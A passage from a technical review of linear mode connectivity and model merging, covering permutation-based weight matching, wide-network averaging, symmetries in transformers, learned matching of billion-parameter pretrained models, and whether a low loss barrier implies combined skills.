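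So an architecture can have perfect solutions that no permutation connects. If independently trained networks do connect after matching, part of the reason must be that training favours solutions that matching can connect. Ainsworth and colleagues believe the same construction would work inside larger networks, and they leave open how SGD avoids such solutions.

A search for a good neuron order can fail even when one exists. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching failed to remove the barrier between networks trained for fewer than about 80 passes through the data, although the order from the end of training worked on those same networks. They therefore do not count a failed search as evidence for or against connectivity.

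Sharma and colleagues also checked whether matching depends on the stability that Frankle and colleagues had studied. Most of the networks that Ainsworth and colleagues merged successfully were already stable at the start of training, which might have explained why matching worked. By changing the training procedure, Sharma and colleagues produced stable networks that matching did not connect and unstable networks that it did. Stability therefore doesn't determine whether matching succeeds, at least with the search methods they used.

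### What matching does to the weights

*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) found that weight matching barely changes the distance between two networks' weights. Weight matching therefore probably doesn't succeed by bringing the weights so close together that the points in between must also have low loss, though that would be a natural explanation.

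| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier at midpoint | Barrier predicted from the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 7% | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 7% | 0.17 | 7.52 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 122 | 100 | 18% | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81 | 65 | 20% | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Fashion-MNIST is a set of small clothing images. A negative barrier means the merged network had a lower loss than the originals. The last column predicts the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends, which should work if the ends are close together. The prediction was about right for MNIST but far too high for the other networks, so closeness cannot explain their low barriers.

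Ito and colleagues explain the result by splitting each weight matrix into its singular vectors. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and the singular values $s_i$ are numbers. To multiply an input by $W$, one takes the part of the input that lies along each $v_i$, stretches it by $s_i$, and sends it out along $u_i$. A piece with a small $s_i$ hardly affects the output unless the input lies mostly along its $v_i$.

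Reordering neurons rotates the singular vectors but leaves the singular values alone. This turns out to be enough, because ten networks trained from different random seeds had almost the same singular values in their hidden layers. They differed in the directions. For each layer, weight matching maximizes

$$\sum_{i,j} s_i^A s_j^B\ \left(u_i^A \cdot P_\ell u_j^B\right)\left(v_i^A \cdot P_{\ell-1} v_j^B\right),$$

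where the superscripts name the network and the dots are inner products. The weights $s_i^A s_j^B$ are large only when both singular values are large, so matching mainly lines up the strongest directions and leaves most of the others unaligned.

This can leave the distance nearly unchanged. For example, suppose a layer's matrix in each network has one singular value of 10 and 400 singular values of 1, and the two matrices have no directions in common. The squared length of each is $100 + 400 = 500$, so they are $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ apart. Aligning only the strongest direction reduces the distance by 11%, to $\sqrt{800} \approx 28.3$, but an input along that direction now gives the same output in both networks. Averaging the matrices keeps the shared singular value at 10 and halves the others to 0.5.

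This can help a real network only if the inputs to its hidden layers lie mostly along the strong directions, and Ito and colleagues found that they do. They also found that, after weight matching, the strong directions of a merged fully connected network agreed with those of the originals at more than 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Between two matched VGG-11s or ResNet-20s, however, the agreement was at most about 0.2, so the explanation is less convincing for these deeper networks.

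Activation matching gave similar results, but Ainsworth and colleagues' third method, which searches directly for the lowest midpoint loss, did not. Ito and colleagues used a newer version of this method on ResNet-20s and got a barrier of 0.12, as low as with weight matching, but the distance between the networks stayed at 711 and the agreement between their strong directions was 0.01.

This counts against the idea that independently trained networks combine because their corresponding neurons have been put in the same order. The search found an order that gave a low barrier without visibly lining up the weights. When Ito and colleagues matched two networks to a third, the barrier between those two was also higher with this search than with weight matching. An order chosen for its midpoint loss seems specific to the pair it was chosen for, whereas lining up the strong directions carries over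 somewhat to other pairs, as strong connectivity would require.

### Wide networks that connect in any order

Widening networks lowers the loss barrier that remains after their neurons are matched. The usual explanation is that wider networks have more ways to order their neurons, so a good order is more likely to exist. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) tested whether width alone could lower the barrier by averaging increasingly wide networks without reordering any neurons. The averaged network became steadily more accurate as width increased, and was eventually almost as accurate as the originals.

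The table gives the drop in accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, for the widest networks compared. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over three merges.

| Network and data | Width | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
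| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

Weight matching gave a worse average result in three of the four cases, although the spreads are wide. Shuffling the neurons at random before merging also left the accuracy high. Without matching, two of the barriers are slightly above the 2% that Frankle and colleagues allowed, so "connected" is a slightly loose description, but these networks had no shared training.

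Ito and colleagues had to adjust the merged networks. For VGG-11 and ResNet-20, they recomputed the stored statistics of batch normalization, as Jordan and colleagues recommend. The averaged networks also usually picked the right class but with too little confidence, which raises the loss without affecting accuracy. To correct this, Ito and colleagues multiplied all the logits by one constant, which they chose using a fifth of the test images. On the rest, the barriers without reordering were between 0.01 and 0.09. Without the constant, the loss at the midpoint stayed above that of the original networks.

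Why would averaging unrelated weights work at all? Ito and colleagues' answer is a property they call layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. Let $h_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the output of layer $\ell$. Two networks have this property if, at every layer,

$$h_\ell(x;\theta_\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^\ell\, h_\ell(x;\theta_A) + \alpha^\ell\, h_\ell(x;\theta_B).$$

Each layer of the merged network then outputs a weighted sum of what the two originals output at that layer, and the weights shrink exponentially with depth. At the midpoint of a network with $L$ layers, the final output is

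$$f(x;\theta_{1/2}) = 2^{-L}\big[f(x;\theta_A) + f(x;\theta_B)\big] = 2^{1-L} \cdot \tfrac12\big[f(x;\theta_A) + f(x;\theta_B)\big].$$

The merged network's output is the ensemble's output multiplied by a constant. The constant doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the two make the same predictions. In a network with four layers of weights, the constant is 1/8, so the merged network is underconfident, and multiplying its output by 8 fixes this.

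For example, networks A and B could be two versions of the earlier $|x|$ network, each with four hidden neurons, where A computes $|x|$ with the first two and B with the last two.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | $\lvert x \rvert$ |
| B | $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | $\lvert x \rvert$ |
| Average | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac12 \lvert x \rvert$ |

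Doubling the average's output restores $|x|$. If matching had first moved B's active neurons to the positions of A's, the average would have given $|x|$ without doubling. Averaging therefore works if active neurons in the same position compute the same function, or if the two networks' active neurons occupy different positions and the output is doubled. It fails when neurons that compute different functions share a position, as in the two-neuron version, where the swapped copy cancelled the original.

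In a deep network, staying out of each other's way requires two conditions, which Ito and colleagues prove are sufficient when the layers have no added constants. At the midpoint, the values that enter $\phi$ in layer $\ell$ are

$$2^{-\ell}\big(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + W_A h_B + W_B h_A\big),$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two networks' matrices for that layer and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are their outputs from the layer before. The first condition, reciprocal orthogonality, makes the last two terms zero: one network's weights give no response to the other network's activations. The second, weak additivity, says that applying relu to the sum of the remaining terms gives the same result as applying relu to each and then adding. This holds when the two networks have their active neurons in different positions.

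Both conditions came closer to holding as the networks grew wider. Most neurons in the wide networks received inputs close to zero, and the active neurons of two independent networks overlapped less. At the last layer, the merged network's output pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the ensemble's.

However, width was not enough without sufficiently strong weight decay. Ito and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.003, which makes the weight matrices depend on relatively few directions. When they lowered it to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and both conditions failed in these networks. Ainsworth and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, a sixth of Ito's stronger setting, so results from the two papers at the same width are not directly comparable.

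Another possible explanation is that wide networks tolerate any change to their weights, but experiments by Ito and colleagues count against it. When they moved a trained network in a random direction, by up to the distance to an independently trained one, performance barely dropped in the widest networks. Yet if these networks tolerated any change, averaging two trained networks would also keep the loss low without recalibration, and it did not.

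These results suggest another explanation for the result of the three-network test by Sharma and colleagues. If barriers fall with width whatever the order of the neurons, they will also fall between two networks that were each matched to a third. The trend could then come from width itself, which would make it weaker evidence that each network has one special order.

Widening a network doesn't always lower the barrier, either. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues studied a teacher-student model, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. As the student became wider, the barrier that remained after matching fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. Comparing only two widths could therefore suggest the wrong trend.

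### Networks whose neurons keep their places

One way to test whether loss barriers come from the arbitrary order of neurons is to train networks whose neurons cannot be swapped without changing the network's function. If the symmetry explanation is right, independently trained networks of this kind should connect without matching.

Lim and colleagues built such networks in 2024. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) describes them as networks in which some entries of each weight matrix are random constants that training cannot change. The constants are part of the architecture, so every training run has the same ones in the same positions. Moving a neuron to another position would give it different constants, so a reordered network generally computes a different function. These networks can connect without matching, as the symmetry explanation predicts.

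Other ways of removing the symmetry have not had this effect. For example, Lim and colleagues found that fixing only the biases in each layer was not enough. To explain the difference, Bürgin and colleagues examine whether neurons are identifiable, meaning that the neuron in a given position learns the same role in independent training runs. An architecture may rule out exact reordering but still allow neurons to swap roles with almost no increase in loss on the inputs the network receives.

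They measure the cost by the smallest trainable weights with which a given neuron can do a given job. In one of their examples, each input has four coordinates but varies in only two directions,

$$(1, \varepsilon, 0, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0, 0, 1, \varepsilon).$$

Neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth coordinates, and neuron 2 only the second and third. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, neuron 1 can detect the first direction with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 100 to detect the second. The reverse is true for neuron 2. Training favours small weights, so neuron 1 should learn to detect the first direction and neuron 2 the second in every run. If $\varepsilon = 1$, each neuron needs the same size of weight to detect either direction. The neurons still have different connections, but they are interchangeable on these inputs, so which neuron detects which direction can again vary by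 chance between runs.

Fixed random weights make swapping expensive when they are large compared with the trainable ones and when the data varies in many directions. In a layer with $m$ neurons whose inputs vary in $k$ directions, Bürgin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap between the two most similar neurons' fixed weights, as far as the data can reveal it. The bound is proportional to

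$$\sqrt{k}\; m^{-2/k}.$$

With 512 neurons and $k = 100$, the factor $m^{-2/k}$ is about 0.88. With $k = 1$ it is about 0.000004, so some neurons may have nearly identical fixed parts and be able to swap roles with little effect on the network's output. The researchers suggest that this is why fixing only the biases didn't work, since the fixed parts then differ in only one dimension.

These networks support the symmetry explanation, but two of them trained independently also share exactly the same large fixed weights, which averaging leaves unchanged. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the trainable part of a layer is small compared with the fixed part, the layer's output changes almost linearly between the two networks. Low barriers could therefore come from this large shared component as well as from consistent neuron order. A two-layer network dominated by its fixed weights also cannot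 learn certain functions well. Separating the effect of neuron order from that of shared weights would require keeping neurons in place while having the networks share less of their weights.

### Which experiment would separate the explanations

The strongest defense of the symmetry explanation is that people rarely use networks 16 or 32 times the normal width. At normal width, matching still removed most of the barrier between ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Transferring the pattern of pruned weights also worked only after matching, which would be hard to explain if neuron order didn't matter. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that averaging without matching typically needs wider networks than averaging with it, and they tested averaging without matching only on small-image datasets. Neuron order therefore seems to cause much of the barrier at ordinary widths, even if it matters less in wider networks.

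To separate the explanations, researchers could independently train pairs of networks at many widths, from normal to 32 times normal, with both strong and weak weight decay. They would merge each pair in its original order, in a random order and after weight matching, and apply the same corrections to every merged network. If good merging depends on matching corresponding neurons, the matched networks should do better than the randomly ordered ones at every width. If wide networks combine because their active neurons rarely overlap, that advantage should disappear as width grows. It might even reverse, since matching moves active neurons onto the same positions.

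The barrier alone would not show how a merge had worked, so the experiment should also measure how strongly one network's weights respond to the other's activations. Ito and colleagues use the ratio

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_A h_B\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_A h_A\|}$$

for this. If the neurons correspond closely, $h_B$ is nearly the same as $h_A$ and $r$ is close to 1. If the networks stay out of each other's way, $r$ is close to 0. For unmatched networks, they found that it fell with width in every layer after the first.

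Measuring $r$ might also explain how the orders found by minimizing the midpoint loss directly remove the barrier without lining up the strong directions of the weights. Perhaps the search finds orders that keep the two networks' neurons apart, even at widths where a random order would make them collide. A low $r$ after such a search would support this and would mean that a permutation can remove a barrier without matching neurons.

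## Does matching extend to transformers and large pretrained models?

Most of the matching experiments so far used fully connected or convolutional image classifiers. In those networks, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, so few kinds of weight change besides reordering the neurons leave the output unchanged. In parts of a transformer, one matrix follows another with no nonlinear function in between, and many more kinds of weight change preserve the output. Two transformers can therefore differ in ways that reordering neurons cannot undo.

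### Symmetries inside an attention head

A transformer represents each token, such as a piece of text or a patch of an image, as a list of numbers. Its feed-forward layers process each token separately, and their hidden neurons can be reordered as before. Its attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't matter.

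Inside a head, three matrices turn a token $x_m$ into a query $W_Q x_m$, a key $W_K x_m$ and a value $W_V x_m$. How much token $m$ draws on token $n$ depends on the inner product of $m$'s query and $n$'s key:

$$s_{mn} = (W_Q x_m)^\top (W_K x_n) = x_m^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_n.$$

Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ affects this score. For any invertible matrix $M$, we can replace $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^\top)^{-1} W_K$, and the product stays the same:

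$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^\top)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top M^\top (M^\top)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The values can be transformed in the same way. A fourth matrix $W_O$ turns the head's weighted sum of values into its output, and replacing $W_V$ with $M W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$ leaves that output unchanged.

Suppose an attention head's tokens, queries and keys are single numbers. Query and key weights of $(2, 3)$ and $(-2, -3)$ both give the score $6 x_m x_n$. Averaging the two heads gives weights of $(0, 0)$, so every score is zero and the head attends equally to all tokens. Permutation can't align the heads because there is only one coordinate, but applying $M = -1$ to one head's query and key weights before averaging does.

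How much freedom the queries and keys have depends on how the transformer encodes the order of the tokens. The original method adds a position-dependent vector to each token, which changes the head's input but not its symmetries. Many current language models use rotary encodings instead. These group the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score becomes

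$$s_{mn} = x_m^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{m-n} W_K\, x_n,$$

where the rotation $R_{m-n}$ depends on the distance between the tokens. It now sits between $M^\top$ and its inverse, so they cancel only if $M^\top$ commutes with every such rotation. The matrices that do so can only rotate and scale each pair separately. For queries with 64 entries, this reduces the free numbers in $M$ from 4,096 to 64. The values and outputs keep their full freedom.

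Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that, apart from a negligible set of weights, two rotary attention layers compute the same function only if reordering the heads and applying these changes of basis turns one layer into the other. The theorem covers a single attention layer, and nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a whole transformer.

### Four classes of transformation

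A further symmetry involves all the layers at once. Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, a list of numbers called the residual stream. Later layers normalize this list before reading it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the list by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change. We can therefore rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output, if we adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, but the neighbouring weights can absorb that step, so transformers that use it have the same symmetry once rewritten this way.

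Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sorted these transformations into four classes.

| Class | What it does | Where a transformer allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders units | Feed-forward neurons |
| Semi-permutation | Can also split a unit into shares that add up to 1 | Attention heads, and feed-forward neurons that use relu |
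| Orthogonal | Rotates or reflects | The residual stream |
| Invertible | Makes any reversible linear change | The query-key and value-output products |

Theus and colleagues present each class as a subset of the next, but this isn't quite right, because splitting a unit in half is not a rotation. Semi-permutations also add nothing when the two networks have equal numbers of units, because splitting a unit would require an extra one.

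To test the framework, they trained small vision transformers from different random seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two small GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. They extended weight matching, which uses no data, to these networks by adding a rotation of the residual stream and matching heads by their query-key and value-output products. Their learned matching starts from the resulting transformation and trains it on the original task, lowering the loss of merged models near the midpoint. The table gives the barriers.

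| Method | Uses data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | Yes | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | No | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | Yes | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Permutations alone left a clear barrier even after training. Allowing a rotation removed the barrier for the image models but only reduced it to 0.41 for the language models. A barrier of that size multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and roughly measures how many next tokens are plausible under the model's predictions.

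We can't tell from these barriers whether a merged model beat either parent. Theus and colleagues use Entezari and colleagues' definition of the barrier, so it can't fall below zero even if the midpoint is better than both parents.

### Matching heads without data

Theus and colleagues matched heads by their matrix products but did not align the individual matrices within each head. Tran and colleagues developed a method for aligning these matrices, also without data. It first matches the heads by comparing their products, then finds the change of basis that brings the individual matrices in each matched pair closest together.

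For six-layer transformers with four heads per layer, the chosen head order was on average between the second and fifth best of the 24 possible orders. Reordering heads without changing the basis left 62% to 91% of the loss barrier from plain averaging, while the full method left about 7% to 11%.

However, Tran and colleagues made the networks in these tests by taking a trained transformer, resetting its first attention layer to random weights and retraining only that layer, several times with different seeds. The networks therefore shared all their other weights and were not independently trained. Linear connectivity appeared reliably for both text and images. The tests also used plain averaging as the comparison, so they don't show whether merging improved on either parent.

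When they reset the whole model, they found connectivity only on small datasets. They did not find it on ImageNet or three larger text datasets, even after trying many head orders and seeds. They suggest that larger models and datasets may make the loss surface too complex for linear connectivity. But they point out that a failed search can't establish this, because nobody has a complete list of a transformer's symmetries or can certify that a matching is the best available. Their method also leaves out the rotation of the residual stream, which Theus and colleagues had needed to get connectivity.

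### Pretrained models with up to seven billion weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied learned matching to models that other groups had trained and published. They paired models of the same architecture from separate training runs, often on different data. For example, at each size of the Pythia language models, they paired a model trained on a large text collection with one trained on a version with duplicates removed.

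Their method works as follows.

1. Match the two models by their weights, and fix the resulting order of heads and feed-forward neurons.
2. Give each model its own trainable transformation, made up of a rotation and scaling of the residual stream and a change of basis inside every head.
3. Pick a random point on the line between the transformed models and measure its loss on a batch of data.
4. Adjust both transformations to lower that loss, and repeat.

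The transformations keep a form that leaves each parent's function unchanged throughout. Transforming both models rather than one adds no new possibilities, as Li and Shen prove. For the value matrices $W_A$ and $W_B$ of two matched heads,

$$\tfrac12\left(M_A W_A + M_B W_B\right) = M_A \cdot \tfrac12\left(W_A + M_A^{-1} M_B W_B\right),$$

and the output matrix cancels the common factor $M_A$. The merged head is therefore the same as if only model B had been transformed, by $M_A^{-1} M_B$. Yet training both transformations reduced the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 for the 160-million-weight Pythia, apparently because the search is easier. So the one-sided search had missed a better alignment that was available to it.

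The table gives results on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for five of the language-model pairs.

| Model pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Perplexity of the parents | Perplexity at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
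| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The midpoint was worse than either original model for every pair, including the vision transformers, but far better than the plain average, which had a perplexity of 558 for the largest Pythia model. For two large vision transformers with ImageNet accuracies of 85.8% and 83.0%, the midpoint had an accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 0.1% for the plain average.

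The procedure takes far less compute than pretraining. The smaller models took between several hours and a day on one GPU, and the two largest pairs took about a day on four. For the largest Pythia model, the procedure used about 160 million tokens of text, compared with roughly 300 billion for pretraining.

Some merged models nearer the ends of the line did beat both parents. A tenth of the way between the largest Pythia models, perplexity was 9.7, compared with about 13 for each parent. This improvement probably comes more from adapting to WikiText than from combining the parents' knowledge, because Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText and measured perplexity on held-out WikiText articles. The training couldn't change the parents' functions, but it could improve how the models between them predicted this kind of text.

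The same adaptation makes the barrier look smaller than it is. Perplexity rises from 9.7 near one parent to 15.7 at the midpoint and falls to 9.8 near the other, but the reported barrier of 0.18 compares the midpoint only with the parents themselves. The convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between them, is at least 0.48 for this pair.

On other tasks the merged models lost much of their ability. The billion-weight Pythia answered 83.9% of a set of science questions correctly, while the merged model answered 64.4%. On two other sets, the merged model was only a few points better than the plain average. Li and Shen attribute the losses partly to the small amount of training and expect more training to help.

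### Did the models share a basin all along?

Two models with a barrier between them are not in the same basin. The natural extension of Entezari and colleagues' conjecture to transformers is that some function-preserving transformation, not necessarily a reordering, would put two such models in the same basin. The conjecture requires only that such a transformation exists, so one found by training on data counts as much as one found by comparing weights.

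The transformation has to preserve the network's function exactly. Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, which blend several neurons into one. These often improved the model at the midpoint of the line between the two networks, but they changed the transformed model's function, so the line no longer ended at an equivalent of the original network.

By this standard, their small vision transformers share a basin. Training also probably refined an alignment already visible in the weights. On CIFAR-10, weight matching had removed 79% of the barrier without data. Training then left the order of heads and neurons essentially unchanged, made mostly small corrections to the rotation, and removed the rest of the barrier within one or two passes through the data. When training started without weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes.

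The evidence for large pretrained models is weaker. Weight matching lowered the barrier between the 160-million-parameter Pythia models only from 6.28 to 6.04, and raised the barrier for the next size Li and Shen compared. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the transformations on data. For their mid-sized vision transformer, each model's transformation has about 1.5 million free parameters. With that much freedom, training might be assembling a working network out of two unrelated ones instead of revealing a connection between them.

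A useful control would run the same procedure on two models that should have little in common, such as a normal model and one trained on scrambled labels. If the barrier fell just as far, a low barrier after learned matching would be weak evidence of how the original models were related. The drop on science questions is already a reason for caution, because it shows that a transformation can connect two models on one kind of text without connecting their other abilities.

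### Reordering neurons to keep two networks apart

Removing the barrier with an exact transformation does not necessarily show that two models learned corresponding neurons. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) did the opposite of matching. They searched for neuron permutations that produce reciprocal orthogonality, which means that neither network's weights respond to the other's activations. This condition was met earlier in very wide networks, and they sought it at smaller widths.

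Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the two networks' activations at one hidden layer, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ the matrices that follow. The method looks for the order $P$ that minimizes

$$J(P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|W_A P h_B\|^2 + \|W_B P^\top h_A\|^2\,\right].$$

Both terms are zero when the condition holds exactly. Reordering the next layer doesn't change either term, so the problem can be solved separately for each layer. Each layer's problem is still an NP-hard quadratic assignment problem, so the method searches over blends of permutations and rounds the result to a single permutation. One version estimates the activations from unlabelled inputs, and another uses only the weights.

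Two four-neuron versions of the $|x|$ network might both use their first two neurons, but in opposite orders. Weight matching would swap those neurons in one network. The new method would instead move them to the unused positions, which gives the earlier arrangement whose average has to be doubled.

The researchers tested pairs of image classifiers trained independently on the same data. For VGG-11 at its normal width on CIFAR-10, the original networks averaged 86.7% accuracy. The merged network scored 60.9% without reordering, 80.4% after weight matching and 87.1% with the weights-only version of the new method. That last score exceeds the originals' average by less than the variation between merges. Weight matching was still better for fully connected networks on MNIST. As in the earlier work on wide networks, the merged network's loss matched the originals' only after the researchers rescaled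 its outputs.

Ito and colleagues did not test transformers, but their merged VGG-11 kept the accuracy of the two original networks because those networks' computations ran side by side with little interference. The barrier can therefore be low after reordering even if the neurons do not correspond at all.

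## Does a low loss barrier mean that different skills can be combined?

Most research on loss barriers compares two models trained on the same task, so both ends of the line between their weights have about the same low loss. If the models specialize in different tasks, the loss on a given task may be low at one end and high at the other.

### A zero barrier can hide a lost skill

Suppose model 1 has a loss of 0.1 on task 1, while model 2, which never learned that task, has a loss of 2.0. Their average has a loss of 1.05. For classifiers and language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With this loss, model 1 typically gives the right answer a probability of about 90%, model 2 about 14% and the average about 35%, so the average has lost most of model 1's skill on the task.

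Under the definition that Entezari and colleagues use, the barrier at the midpoint is nevertheless zero:

$$1.05 - \left[\tfrac12 \cdot 0.1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2.0\right] = 0.$$

Ignoring a steady change is sensible for detecting a hump between two solutions, but here the steady change is the skill disappearing.

Frankle and colleagues use the mean of the end losses as the baseline. If the loss changes linearly, it is highest at model 2, and the barrier is $2.0 - 1.05 = 0.95$. This is only half the difference between the parents' losses, so it doesn't indicate a problem with the merge. Song and Zheng use the higher end loss as the baseline, which obscures even more of the change in loss because the barrier is zero unless the loss rises above 2.0 along the line. The table compares the three definitions for three ways the loss on task 1 might change along the line.

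| Loss from model 1 to model 2 | Loss of the average | Barrier above the line between the ends | Barrier above the mean of the ends | Barrier above the higher end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 until the midpoint, then rises steadily to 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Rises steadily all the way | 1.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Rises steadily to 1.9 at the midpoint, then to 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0 |

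The averaged model keeps the whole skill in the first row and loses most of it in the second. No definition of the barrier distinguishes these two cases. Ainsworth and colleagues define the barrier only for models of roughly equal loss, which avoids misleading numbers but leaves the barrier undefined for models that specialize in different tasks.

### What combining skills requires

To combine the skills of several specialists $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, we need one point $\theta^*$ in weight space where every task's loss is low:

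$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta^*) \le \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every task } t,$$

with $\varepsilon$ some small tolerance. Call this composition. Linear mode connectivity concerns one loss at every point on a line, whereas composition concerns several losses at one point, which need not be on that line.

A zero barrier does guarantee something. Under Entezari's definition, if there is no barrier on task 1, the average of two models satisfies

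$$\mathcal{L}_1(\theta_{1/2}) - \mathcal{L}_1(\theta_1) \le \tfrac12\left[\mathcal{L}_1(\theta_2) - \mathcal{L}_1(\theta_1)\right].$$

When both models are good at the task, the right side is small, so the guarantee is strong. When their losses differ by 1.9, the averaged model's loss may be 0.95 higher than the better model's. The guarantee gets weaker with more models. If eight specialists are averaged, the loss on each task can exceed that task's specialist's loss by seven-eighths of the gap between the specialist and the other models, even if there is no barrier anywhere in the region between them. Song and Zheng give a bound that tightens as the models get closer together, and use it to explain why a shared base helps, but their bound is also measured from the mean of the original models' losses.

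Two skills can be impossible to combine even when there is no loss barrier on either task. For example, suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and computes $w|x|$. The right answer is $9x$ on positive inputs and $4|x|$ on negative inputs, so the specialists have $w = 9$ and $w = 4$, and no single value of $w$ can do both tasks. With squared error at $x = \pm 1$, each specialist has a loss of 0 on its own task and 25 on the other. Averaging their weights gives $w = 6.5$, which has a loss of 6.25 on each task. This is below 12.5, the average of the specialists' losses, so there is no barrier.

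Composition can also succeed when there is a loss barrier between the specialists. Take the earlier two-weight network, $a^2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + b^2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, with the same two tasks and base weights $(1, 1)$. Suppose training on task 1 ends at $(-3, 1)$, which computes $9x$ on positive inputs just as $(3, 1)$ does, and training on task 2 ends at $(1, 2)$. The average of the specialists is $(-1, 1.5)$, which outputs $x$ on positive inputs instead of $9x$. Its loss at $x = 1$ is 64, while the specialists' losses there are 0 and 64, which average 32, so the barrier is at least 32. But adding both task vectors, $(-4, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, to the base gives $(-3, 2)$, which does both tasks perfectly.

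The combined model in this example is off the line between its parents. The barrier at the midpoint is more useful for a plain average, because it can reveal a bad combination. If the loss there is more than halfway from the better parent's loss to the worse parent's, the average has lost more than half the gap on that task and can't be a good combination. A zero barrier doesn't show that the average is a good combination.

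### Two networks trained on skewed data

One of Ainsworth and colleagues' merges comes closer to combining skills than their others. They had in mind organizations that can't pool their data for legal or privacy reasons. They divided CIFAR-100 into two parts. The first had 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second had the rest. They trained a ResNet-20 on each part and merged the two networks using weight matching, which needs no data.

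On the combined dataset, the merged network had a lower test loss than either parent and did far better than the plain average. It did worse than both an ensemble of the parents and a single network trained on all the data. It was not more accurate than its parents, but its predicted probabilities were much better calibrated.

A change in confidence alone can produce this pattern. A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on that image, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, though both may misclassify the image. The better calibration suggests that merging mainly made the network less overconfident. If so, the lower loss is weak evidence that the merged network combined its parents' skills.

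The parents were not really specialists, either. Both had seen all 100 classes, and their skews mirrored each other, so they probably had similar losses on the combined dataset. That makes a barrier between them meaningful, but only for one shared task. A test of composition would compare the merged network's accuracy on each group of 50 classes with that of the parent that had seen more examples of those classes.

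### Specialists from two different bases

Combining models trained on different tasks from different base models is harder still. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite, 2024) tested whether neuron matching makes it possible.

1. Train two VGG-16 networks independently on ImageNet.
2. Fine-tune copies of them on up to twelve image tasks, including food, pets, satellite photographs and medical images, with half of the specialists coming from each base.
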